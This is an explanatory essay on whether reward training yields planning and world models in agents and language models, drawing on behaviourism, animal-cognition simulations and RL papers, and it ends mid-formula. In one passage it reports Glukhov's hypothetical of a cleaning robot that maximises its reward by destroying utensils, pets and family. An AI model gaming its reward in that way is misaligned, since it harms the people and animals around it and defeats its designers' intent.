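# Reward Learning and Reasoning in Trained Agents: Whether Reward Alone Produces Planning, and What Follows for Predicting Behaviour

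## What reward training does, and what planning and symbolic reasoning mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does, without showing it the right action. After the program acts and receives a score, a training procedure changes it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have used the method to train networks that play backgammon, Go and Atari games, and they now use it as a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

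The reward is a number that measures how well the program did, but it doesn't specify how to work out a good move. Researchers disagree about what a network learns from this kind of training. It might learn many stored responses, each kept because it once led to a high reward. It might also learn internal representations of the situation, plans that use those representations, or even general rules that apply to cases it never encountered. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from authors using words like "planning" and "model" in different ways. An example with a grid of six squares is enough to define these words.

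### One agent, six squares

| A (start) | B | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The agent (the program that acts) starts on A and can step to any square that shares an edge with its own. It loses 1 point for every step. Stepping onto C earns 10 points and ends the episode.

These points are the *reward*, the number that scores the agent's behaviour during training and that the training procedure uses to change the agent. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. The route A, B, C takes two steps, so its return is 10 − 2 = 8. The route A, D, E, F, C takes four steps, so its return is 10 − 4 = 6.

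The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. Here it could be a table with a row for each square and a probability for each move. A game like Go has far too many positions for a table, so engineers use a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its weights) determine the probabilities. The word "policy" covers everything that happens between observation and action, whether that is a table lookup or a long search.

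*Value* is the return an agent can expect from a square if it keeps to a particular policy. For an agent that always takes the shortest route, A has a value of 8, B has 9 and D has 7. For an agent that picks among the available moves at random, the walk from A to C takes nine and a third steps on average, so the value of A drops to about 0.67. Moves with the same immediate reward can lead to squares with different values. The agent loses 1 point whether it steps from A to B or from A to D, but it can expect a higher return from B.

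### How a return changes a policy

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives separate chapters to value-based, policy-based and model-based methods. Value-based methods estimate values and pick the action with the best estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the action probabilities directly, and their basic rule, the policy-gradient update, is short enough to do by hand:

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

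Here θ is the weights, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s, G is the return that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action just taken more probable. The return scales this change, and a negative return reverses it.

On square A the agent has two moves, right and down, with preferences θ_right and θ_down. The probability of each move is the exponential of its preference divided by the sum of both exponentials. Both preferences start at 0, so each move has probability 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the agent already takes the shortest route from every other square, and we set α to 0.1.

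Suppose the agent goes right and collects a return of 8. The gradient of log π(right) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to θ_right and −0.5 with respect to θ_down. The update adds 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to θ_right and subtracts 0.4 from θ_down. The probability of going right on the next visit rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

Suppose it had gone down instead, for a return of 6. The same arithmetic adds 0.3 to θ_down and subtracts 0.3 from θ_right, raising the probability of going down to about 0.65. The worse route becomes more likely because its return is positive and the rule doesn't compare it with other returns. Training favours going right only over many trials, because going right produces larger updates. When both moves are equally likely, θ_right gains 0.05 per trial on average. Practitioners speed this up by subtracting a baseline from each return, such as the average return of 7. Going right then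 counts as +1 and going down as −1, and either result raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to about 0.525. The average change in θ_right is still 0.05, but the changes vary far less from trial to trial.

The procedure applies the rule to every action in an episode, so a wasted step in an episode that ended well also gets credit. The rule is the same for a deep network, where θ may contain millions of weights or more.

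The formula contains a return and the probability of an action, but no term for how the network arrived at that probability. The update therefore strengthens whatever produced the action, whether that was a stored association or a chain of internal steps that compare routes. Which of the two a network learns depends on its architecture, the task and what happened to be easy to learn, so it can't be predicted from the formula alone.

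### The same grid with a model

Such an agent is *model-free*, meaning that its training adjusts actions or values directly from reward. A *model-based* method also uses an explicit model, which predicts the next square and the reward from a square and a move.

A model-based agent on A that looks two steps ahead has five possible sequences of moves: right-left, right-right, right-down, down-up and down-right. The model predicts that right-right ends on C for a total of 8, and that each of the other four ends elsewhere for a total of −2, so the agent goes right. If the model's predictions are correct, the agent can choose this move without a stored preference for it and without having been on A before.

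From D, the goal is three steps away, so every two-step sequence totals −2 and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. It can search deeper, or it can add a value estimate for the square where each sequence stops. With an estimate of 9 for B and F, sequences that stop there score −2 + 9 = 7, which lets the agent choose. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero combine deeper search with value estimates. AlphaZero searches with the known rules of its game, while MuZero searches with a model it has learned.

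The two agents behave identically until something changes, such as the goal moving from C to D. Once its model includes the new location, the model-based agent predicts a total of 9 for stepping down and does so straight away. An agent whose table gives "right" a probability of 0.99 on square A keeps going right until enough poor returns have lowered that probability.

A model-based agent does not always look ahead when it acts. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes using a model to simulate and compare candidate action sequences, usually called decision-time planning, from using it to train a reactive policy inside imagined episodes, usually called background planning. A policy trained by background planning can respond to square A as mechanically as the table does, because all the simulation took place during training. A world model is also distinct from a planner. *Agentic World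 Modeling* (2026) treats the world model as descriptive, because it approximates how states change, and the planner as normative, because it picks actions to serve an objective. It gives video generators as examples of world models with no planner attached. When a model-based agent fails, the fault may lie in its predictions or in how it uses them, and each fault needs a different repair.

### Habits, plans, representations and symbols

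A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because it earned reward there before, without the agent evaluating its consequences at the time of choice. Psychologists make much the same distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour in animals. Habits can generalise. A network that has learned "go right when open squares lie to the right" may respond sensibly on grids that were not in its training, but the response is still a habit if no step in the computation predicts where going right will lead.

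*Planning* is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences at the time of choice. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give three conditions that an experimenter can check: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state, while neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually also require the agent to consult an explicit world model, which rules out planning in model-free agents by definition. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

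The kind of *world model* needed for planning is information in an agent about how its environment changes in response to actions, such as that stepping right from A leads to B. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a weaker definition that requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network that encodes "the agent is on A" could meet this definition while having no information about where any move leads.

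What they define carefully is closer to a *representation*: an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as carrying it. Suppose a network receives a picture of the grid. Call the true situation w, the process that produces the picture α, and the network's early layers f, so that f(α(w)) is the pattern of activity inside the network. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the situation, say the agent's row and column. The network contains that description if some simple function g, fixed in advance to be (for example) linear, recovers it from the activity:

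g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice g is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. An equally simple function must not be able to compute the description from the raw picture, because then the network's layers have contributed nothing, or from the output, because then the task itself forces the information to be present. The network must also use the information. A linear probe has a lot of freedom when there are thousands of activations, and it may find a fact about the world that later layers ignore. Researchers can test for use with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the internal activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to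 predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and the network wrote positive or negative text depending on the value at which the researchers held that neuron.

A network can represent its environment without planning. It may encode the agent's row and column, the location of the goal, and even the value of the current square, yet map these facts directly to a move without comparing what would happen next. Evidence of such encoding is often used in arguments about planning, though it does not by itself show that the network plans.

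*Symbolic reasoning* is applying general rules to variables or structured expressions, regardless of which items fill them. A symbolic planner for the grid might use one rule: for any squares x and y, if the agent is on x and y is next to x, then moving to y puts the agent on y. The same rule works whether the squares are called A and B or Paris and Lyon, while a table of moves for six named squares covers only those six.

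Planning does not require symbolic reasoning. *World Models* describes systems that encode the current scene as a list of numbers, use a learned function to turn that list and a candidate action into the next list, and then optimise over the simulated futures. Such a system forms and evaluates courses of action, though it may contain nothing that works like a variable. Symbolic reasoning can also happen without planning. Inferring that F has two neighbours from "every corner square has two neighbours" and "F is a corner square" involves no choice of action. A network that computes with numbers might also do something symbol-like, since its arithmetic could in principle implement a rule with variables. The test is how far its performance carries over to items that were not in its training.

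### Training signal, computation, description

Suppose a network trained by policy gradients goes right on A and right again on B. We can ask what signal trained it, what computation it now performs, and which description best explains and predicts its behaviour. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others, even in an environment of six squares, though people often assume it does.

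A "model-free" agent starts from random weights and learns from reward alone, with no explicit model built in by its designers. In conventional model-based systems, Li and colleagues observe, the designers decide where the model sits and how it is learned, so its existence is not in doubt. It is less clear whether a model-free network has learned a model. The weights might implement a lookup, or they might have come to predict the results of moves because doing so raised the return. Bush and colleagues report finding plans of this kind in a model-free agent for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An earlier survey, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses the term "implicit model-based" learning for the middle ground, in which a system acquires both the model and the planning through end-to-end training.

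Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. Without one, they write, researchers struggle to define "model-based" and "model-free" agents precisely, though a few exact definitions exist. If it is uncertain which agents these labels describe, the labels are a poor guide to how an agent works internally.

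Several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. If C was the brightest square in every training episode, the network's record fits "it steps right whenever it is on A", "it heads for C" and "it heads for the brightest square". If a different square becomes the brightest, these descriptions no longer all predict the same moves. A description can also predict well while being wrong about the mechanism. "It takes the shortest route to C" perfectly predicts the moves of a table with the correct move in every row, even though the table compares no routes. Conversely, knowing that a network runs a search gives little help in predicting its moves until one also knows which outcomes the search scores as good.

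### Where language-model agents differ

A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses one notation of states, actions and rewards for both grid worlds and language models. A language model's training history is different, however, because reward is introduced late in training.

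The model is first trained to predict text. At every position in a very large body of writing, training raises the log-probability of the token that the human author wrote. This has the same form as a policy-gradient update with the return fixed at 1 and the action chosen by the human author instead of the model. Text prediction provides much more information than reward, because it gives a correct answer for each token, while reward may give one number for an answer thousands of tokens long.

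Developers then train the model on demonstrations or preferences, and often both. Demonstrations are examples of good responses, which the model learns to predict as it did other text. Preferences come from people comparing pairs of responses. A common method trains a second network to predict which response people will favour and uses its score as the reward. Other methods use the comparisons to adjust the model directly.

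Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes next. It trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code with tests. Suppose the model writes eight answers to one problem and the checker accepts two. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average as a baseline gives each correct answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update pushes the probability of every token in an answer up or down according to the sign and size of that answer's adjusted score. A false start inside a correct answer therefore gets the same upward push as the step that corrected it.

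Developers mix and repeat these stages, so the order is a simplification. In *reward-only training*, an agent like the one on the grid starts from random weights and learns only from reward, but these systems also learn from text. If a language model plans or applies general rules after RLVR, it may have acquired the ability from text that people wrote while planning and applying rules. Researchers dispute how much the reward stage adds, and the answer depends on the *base model*, which is the model before the reward training in question. In some papers the base model has already learned to follow instructions, while in others it has only predicted text.

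Language-model agents also have more places where planning could occur. Many write a *chain of thought*, text that precedes the final answer. Given the six-square grid in words, a model might write that right and right again reaches C, that going down takes four steps, and that it will therefore go right. Those sentences have the form of a plan, but only an experiment can settle whether they produced the choice or the network's activations had already determined it before the first sentence. Planning could also occur in the surrounding software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. A harness could ask the model for several candidate moves, ask it to predict where each one leads,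 and keep the best. That agent would plan by any of the definitions above, even if the network inside it never compared two futures in a single pass.

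## The first position: the history of reward explains the behaviour

A behaviourist would say that the agent in the six-square grid steps right on A because doing so earned high returns during training. On this view, the squares, the rewards and the training record are enough to explain the step, without asking what happens inside the agent or mentioning a map or a plan. Psychologists developed this position for animals and people in the first half of the twentieth century, and most of their successors abandoned it. Its remaining defenders cite neural networks as evidence that it was right.

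### Reward, stimulus and silent speech

The core of the position is the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those followed by discomfort become less likely. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change, much as the return scales the policy-gradient update. Thorndike defined a satisfying state behaviourally, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

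Delaying a reward weakens its effect. Thorndike imagined a cat that can open a box by turning a button. If the door opens one second after the turn, the cat soon forms the habit, but if it opens after 500 seconds, the cat almost certainly never will. He added a law of exercise, under which a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often the two have occurred together.

Thorndike thought these two laws covered all learning, including abstract thought. For example, a student learns to say "triangle" to large and small figures, red and white ones, steel and wooden ones. Every figure has three straight sides, but only some share a particular colour or material, so the response's bond with three-sidedness grows strong while its other bonds stay weak. The student can then name a triangle unlike any in the lessons. Behaviourists use this account to answer the objection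 that stored responses could never amount to a general rule.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the following generation, explicitly added the situation to the formula. In one of his examples, a pigeon gets food for stretching its neck when a light is on but not when it is off, and eventually it stretches only when the light is on. Skinner called this combination of stimulus (the light), response (the stretch) and consequence (the food) a three-term contingency. The light changes the probability of the stretch but doesn't force it the way a loud bang forces a flinch. A policy likewise specifies the probability of an action in each situation.

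Skinner was willing to discuss thoughts, unlike some behaviourists. He argued in *Behaviorism at fifty* (put online in 2010) that a science of behaviour has to deal with events inside the skin, without assuming that they have a special nature. On his account, thinking is largely covert behaviour, shaped by the same laws as visible behaviour. He thought speech in particular can become silent because it needs no special physical surroundings and because speakers are also their own listeners, so unspoken words can still affect them (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 17*).

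Skinner gave inner events little weight as explanations. If we say that a man drinks because he is thirsty, we still have to find out what made him thirsty, and once we know how long he has gone without water, we can predict the drinking directly from that. Skinner noted that this works only if deprivation reliably determines the inner state and the inner state reliably determines the drinking. He also conceded that independent information about the inner state would predict behaviour better, because it describes the organism as it is now and spares us from reconstructing its past, but he thought scientists seldom, if ever, had such information. Researchers who study a neural network can record all its activations, so his practical reason for ignoring inner states is much weaker there.

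Other psychologists have found this treatment of thought unstable. Begelman (2013), in *B. F. Skinner on Private Events*, quotes Skinner's view that a private event is at best one link in a causal chain, and asks why thoughts should have so little causal power if they are the same kind of thing as public behaviour. Some later behaviourists changed the doctrine. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science calls it an error to think that a science of overt action doesn't need to understand thinking.

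### Bugallo's translation to neural networks

In 2026 Mehdi Bugallo, an essayist based in Lille, applied Skinner's framework to AI in the journal *AI & Society* and then in a longer essay. A contributor to the blogs of ABAI, the Association for Behavior Analysis International, recommended the journal piece and compared it to Skinner's complaint that fictional inner causes distract people from causes they can do something about. Bugallo's correspondences are direct:

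| Behaviourist term | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Stimuli that set the occasion for a response | The prompt |
| Overt behaviour | The output layer |
| Covert behaviour | The hidden layers, between input and output |
| Law of effect | Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error |
| Behavioural chain | Generated tokens, each of which becomes part of the stimulus for the next |
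| Inherited endowment | Architecture, which researchers vary and select |

Bugallo argues that training leaves the network with a vast number of small associations rather than whole answers, and that a new prompt triggers a combination of them that may never have occurred before. In his view, small models capture local regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. Larger models also have room for relations abstract enough to count as rules, and training favours these because they reduce error more efficiently than surface matching. This is Thorndike's account of the triangle on a much larger scale, and it allows for most of what other researchers call reasoning.

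For Bugallo, the learning mechanism, the capacity, the initial wiring and the history of reward fully explain an act. In his view, Einstein discovered relativity because progress on certain problems was rewarding in his world and because his brain had the capacity and wiring to learn from it. He considers it futile, for brains and networks alike, to explain an act by tracing the structure that produced it, because many different structures could have produced the same act, given enough capacity and an environment that favoured the same behaviour.

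The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow once circumstances change. On the grids where the goal was always the brightest square, one network might come to depend on brightness and another on location, despite identical histories of reward. If the same history can produce structures that respond differently to a new situation, we can't use that history to predict the response. This is the weak link that Skinner allowed for. Bugallo could include each network's random starting weights in its "initial wiring", and the full history would then determine the response in principle. But the surest way to predict the response from such a detailed history is to repeat the training and watch what the resulting network does.

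### How reward can reach an act that earns nothing

Planning looks like the hardest case for a theory of past rewards, and animal researchers have claimed to find it in several species. Scientific American's *Ravens Can Plan Ahead* reported a 2017 study in which Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to get food out of a puzzle box with a stone. The ravens also learned to trade a bottle cap to a human for food. Later, with the box absent, or before a trade was possible, they chose the stone or the cap over useless objects and a small piece of food, although they had to wait to use the chosen tool or cap, for 17 hours in one experiment. Picking up a bottle cap is not itself rewarded, and Thorndike's cat could not learn across a delay of 500 seconds.

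The associative explanation relies on *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding in its own right. Animal trainers use it when they teach a dog that a click precedes food and then reward new tricks with the click alone. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, turned the idea into a model with two kinds of memory. One stores v, the estimated value of performing a behaviour B in a situation S. The other stores w, the learned value of being in the situation. After the animal does B in S and arrives in a new situation S′, both change:

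Δv(S→B) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of a situation, which is high for food and zero for a bottle cap, and α is the learning rate. Each update moves the stored value partway towards the total value of whatever came next.

Lind (2018) simulated the raven study with this model in *What can associative learning do for planning?* The chain for the cap is see cap → take cap → see human → give cap → receive food. Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the food to 6 and the starting value of every behaviour to 1. We can do the calculation by hand if we start w at 0 and leave out the small penalty that Lind applied to each act.

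On the first trial, the raven takes the cap and arrives in front of the human, who has no value yet, so the value of taking the cap falls from 1 to 0.8. The raven then gives the cap and receives food. The value of giving rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2, and the human's value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the cap leads to the human, whose value is now 1.2, so the value of taking the cap rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88.

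| Trials completed | Value of giving the cap | Learned value of the human | Value of taking the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.54 | 1.49 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

The ravens had 35 training trials with the cap before the tests began. We now give the simulated raven a choice among the cap, a small piece of food worth 2, and three useless objects that it has already tried five times each without reward. If we convert values into probabilities with the same exponential rule as on the grid, the raven takes the cap about 97% of the time. If we remove w from the model, taking the cap never gains value because no food directly follows it. The raven then picks the small food about 59% of the time and the cap about 8%.

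The delay no longer matters much, because the raven's preference for the cap is a long-term memory acquired before the test. Patience can develop in the same way. In another simulation by Enquist and colleagues, an animal could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5, and it learned to wait once the situation that followed waiting had acquired value. This scheme is closely related to temporal-difference learning. On the grid, B likewise gets its value from C, the next square.

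Lind used the same learning settings throughout and reproduced several patterns in the raven results and in an earlier study of bonobos and orangutans. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, apparently because they had more training and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. Their performance also dipped and recovered in the same experiments as the real animals' did. The fit was worst in the last ape experiment, where two new apes brought back the right tool on only 2 of 16 occasions, fewer than in the simulation. Lind suggests that a higher behaviour cost in the model would narrow the gap, but changing a parameter after seeing the results would make the agreement less impressive. He also didn't know what values the animals started with, so the comparison is mostly of patterns.

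The paper makes the modest and well-supported claim that associative learning can't be ruled out in these studies. Whether the simulated ravens plan depends on the definition. The model meets Osvath and Kabadayi's definition, which requires decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently perceive. It doesn't meet the definition used by Bush and colleagues, which requires an agent to form plans and evaluate their consequences. Lind says that such models cannot simulate different outcomes. The simulated raven picks up the cap because of a stored number, without representing the later exchange, so its choice is a habit even though it serves a future outcome.

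### Does text prediction follow the law of effect?

The simulated raven learned from the consequences of its actions, but a language model in its first stage of training does not, because the updates strengthen tokens that human authors chose. Bugallo overlooks this difference when equating gradient descent with the law of effect.

One repair is to imagine that the model guesses the next token and earns 1 point if the guess matches the text. Call the token in the text y, and the probability the model gives it π(y). The model guesses y in a fraction π(y) of cases, so the average policy-gradient update is

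π(y) · ∇ log π(y)

whereas text prediction applies ∇ log π(y) every time. Both push in the same direction for any one token, and to that extent the repair works. But if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01, the rewarded guesser learns from it at a hundredth of the rate.

The two rules also lead to different final probabilities. Suppose that 70% of texts continue "she drank a cup of" with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". Rewarded guessing pushes the model towards answering "tea" every time, because that gets the most reward, while text prediction settles at a probability of 0.7 for "tea" and 0.3 for "coffee".

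Another repair treats the author's token as the model's own action and gives it a fixed return of 1, which makes the two updates match. But every token in the training text must then earn the same reward, whether it belongs to a proof or a mistake. Learning then depends on how often a token has followed a context, not on the consequences of producing it. This is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise, though he meant responses the animal itself had made.

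Thorndike considered the same problem in children learning to speak, and his answer resembles the guessing game. He argued that children babble, and that the adult's word sets the standard for which of their own sounds will satisfy them or earn a reward. Children of the same age who were asked to say "Christmas" might say "kissus", "mus" or even "hi-yi". He found no proof that hearing a word by itself creates a tendency to say it. Text prediction has roughly the effect he doubted, since it strengthens a response that the learner has never made.

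This matters because trial and error can take so many attempts. Lind and Jon-And (2025) point out in *Sequences and animal intelligence* that an animal with 10 behaviours needs about 1,000 attempts to find one rewarding sequence of three, and 10 billion to find one of ten. Young chimpanzees take nearly four years to assemble the five actions that crack a nut. A language model choosing from 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens. It can learn from reward only because text prediction has already made sensible sequences likely.

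The law of effect applies to RLVR as it stands, because RLVR scores answers that the model wrote. It also applies to reward-only training in games. For text prediction, the behaviourist can still say that training history shaped the behaviour, but almost nobody disputes that claim, and it does not depend on the law of effect.

### The charge of repeating psychology's mistake

In *Beyond Behavior*, Amir Konigsberg (2026) criticises AI researchers for never having left behaviourism, the approach Bugallo urges them to return to. He traces the problem to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of whether their conversation passes for a person's. He argues that AI researchers have judged systems by their outputs ever since, and describe a high score on a reasoning benchmark as evidence of reasoning.

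Konigsberg mainly argues that many mechanisms can produce the same output. A correct answer to a mathematics problem might come from breaking the problem into parts, from memory of a near-identical problem, or from a quirk in the question's wording. The score is the same in each case, although the cases lead to different expectations about unfamiliar problems. He cites experiments from 2023 in which researchers added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems and saw the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models drop, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Anyone who had relied on the original scores would have overestimated how well the models would do on the altered problems.

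Konigsberg says psychologists once had the same difficulty and overcame it by using behaviour to test theories about inner processes. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as though people were turning the object in their minds. A researcher who recorded only whether the answers were right would have missed this pattern. Konigsberg wants AI researchers to combine this kind of evidence with direct inspection of networks, and to keep behavioural tests as one source among several.

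A behaviourist has a good reply to part of this. Skinner never denied that inner events exist, as Konigsberg acknowledges in a footnote, and he never proposed judging an organism by a single test score. An experimenter who adds an irrelevant sentence and records the answer has changed a stimulus and measured a response, just as Skinner did with the light. Response times are behaviour too. The researchers who exposed the weakness in arithmetic ran a better behavioural experiment, although Konigsberg writes that they had to go beyond the behavioural framework. The behaviourist can also use the training history. A near-copy of a test problem in the training text is a reason to suspect that the model answered from memory.

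However, the reply does not refute Konigsberg's central point. A finite set of tests can always fit more than one mechanism, and a large model's training text is too long for anyone to read through to find the relevant passage. When behaviour and training history don't establish which mechanism the model uses, inspecting the network may do so, and Bugallo gives no good reason not to inspect it.

### What would count against the position

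Konigsberg also asks anyone who claims that a system reasons to specify which findings would prove the claim false. We can ask the same of the behaviourist. Suppose researchers find something that looks like a plan inside a game-playing network, and show that changing it changes the moves. Bugallo can answer that the plan is covert behaviour shaped by reward, which would be true of any plan that a network acquired from reward. If every inner process counts as covert behaviour, then no discovery inside a network can refute the claim that behaviour, overt and covert, comes from its history. The claim is then compatible with both networks that look ahead and networks that don't, so we can't use it to tell which kind we have.

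The claim that tracing inner structure is futile is easier to test. Someone could refute it by using a network's activations to predict correctly what the network will do in a new situation, where its training history is consistent with several behaviours.

The chaining model is easier to prove wrong because it specifies the mechanism. It implies that an act has no learned value until experience has connected it to a reward, and that long sequences are very hard to find without guidance. In Neuroscience News's *Learning Makes Animals Intelligent*, Stefano Ghirlanda, one of the model's creators, says it explains why animals get stuck in counterproductive behaviour, such as a hamster running in its wheel with food beside it. In the model's equations, the value of taking a cap changes only when the raven takes one and sees what follows. The model therefore cannot account for a raven that learns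 in some other way that humans have stopped giving rewards for caps and ignores the very next one it is offered.

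## The second position: reward training can build planners

The simulated raven picked up the bottle cap because of a stored number. Researchers who hold the second position accept that reward can produce such habits. But when an agent can earn a high return only by anticipating where its actions will lead, they expect training to favour networks that represent the world and compute with those representations. A table of moves is enough for six squares, but in a warehouse whose shelves move every night, nobody could fill in a table for every layout. A network that works out routes there would earn more reward than one that recalls them.

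The policy-gradient update strengthens whatever produced a rewarded action. The position therefore depends on the claim that, for some tasks, only a computation that looks ahead reliably produces good actions. Supporters have argued for this claim with examples and, more recently, with mathematical proofs.

### One reward, many abilities

The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument from examples in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that the abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise in an agent that maximises one reward in a rich environment. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to make less of it. Nobody would need to train these abilities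 separately, because each serves the same reward, and planning would arise in the same way.

Silver and Sutton went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world rather than from human writing, and that rewards should come from measurable effects rather than people's judgements of an answer. They also suggested that an agent could think ahead by learning a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward, and reasoning with that model instead of only imitating human reasoning in text. The 2021 paper had largely left the mechanism to be found by training.

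Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints, which come from human intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a safe robot, but it weakens the claim about abilities less, since a robot that eliminates every source of mess also has to perceive, remember and anticipate. The example does show that a reward doesn't guarantee a particular list of abilities, because the destructive robot doesn't need to be able to encourage children to be tidy.

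Glukhov's economic examples are harder to answer. He argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, and that people commit crimes even when other activities would pay them much better. A defender of the thesis can count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward, but with enough additions of this kind the thesis fits any behaviour. This is less of a problem for trained networks, because engineers write down the reward before training starts and can't revise it afterwards to fit what the network did.

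Glukhov also calls the thesis a modern form of radical behaviourism, with states in place of stimuli and actions in place of responses. Silver and his co-authors had expected the comparison, and Glukhov quotes their reply that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it allows an agent to construct and use internal state. He answers that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but considered them secondary to the history of reinforcement.

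He is right about Skinner, but a narrower version of the reply still holds. Skinner wanted to predict an act from its history and skip the inner state. *Reward is enough* also traces behaviour to reward, but it lets inner states help to explain that behaviour. Reward explains why the robot has a memory, and the contents of that memory explain where the robot looks for the plates. If someone moves the plates while the robot watches, we can predict where it will look, although its history of reward is the same as before.

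The more damaging objection is that the thesis predicts little. It leaves open how demanding an environment must be before reward produces a planner instead of a large collection of habits, and how much training this would take.

### A proof that competent agents encode a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model.

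The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far, and always returns the same action for the same input. The set-up contains no reward, and the proof assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or built.

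A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach A, then be on B one step later", and goals can be joined with "or". The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. The authors measure competence with a *regret bound*, which compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best agent reaches the goal)

This must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. The number δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach some goal 60% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 54% of the time.

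The proof extracts transition probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. We can follow it on the grid by making square A slippery, so that a step right from A reaches B with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent on A. All other moves work, and reaching C no longer ends the episode. We place the agent on E and let it pursue either of two goals:

- step left first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed at most *r* times;
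- step right first, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed more than *r* times.

The agent can't influence how often the slippery step works, so the best it can do is choose the goal that is more likely to be met. Its first move shows which goal it chose.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
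| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As we raise *r*, an optimal agent switches from right to left at 7. It switches there only if the slippery step works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. An observer who knows nothing about the floor can therefore estimate how slippery it is from the agent's first moves, without seeing it step on A. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.001 wide. The estimate is less precise if the agent is less competent. If δ is 0.4, the agent may still step right when *r* is 7, because 38% is more than 0.6 × 62%, which is about 37%.

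For a transition with true probability P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

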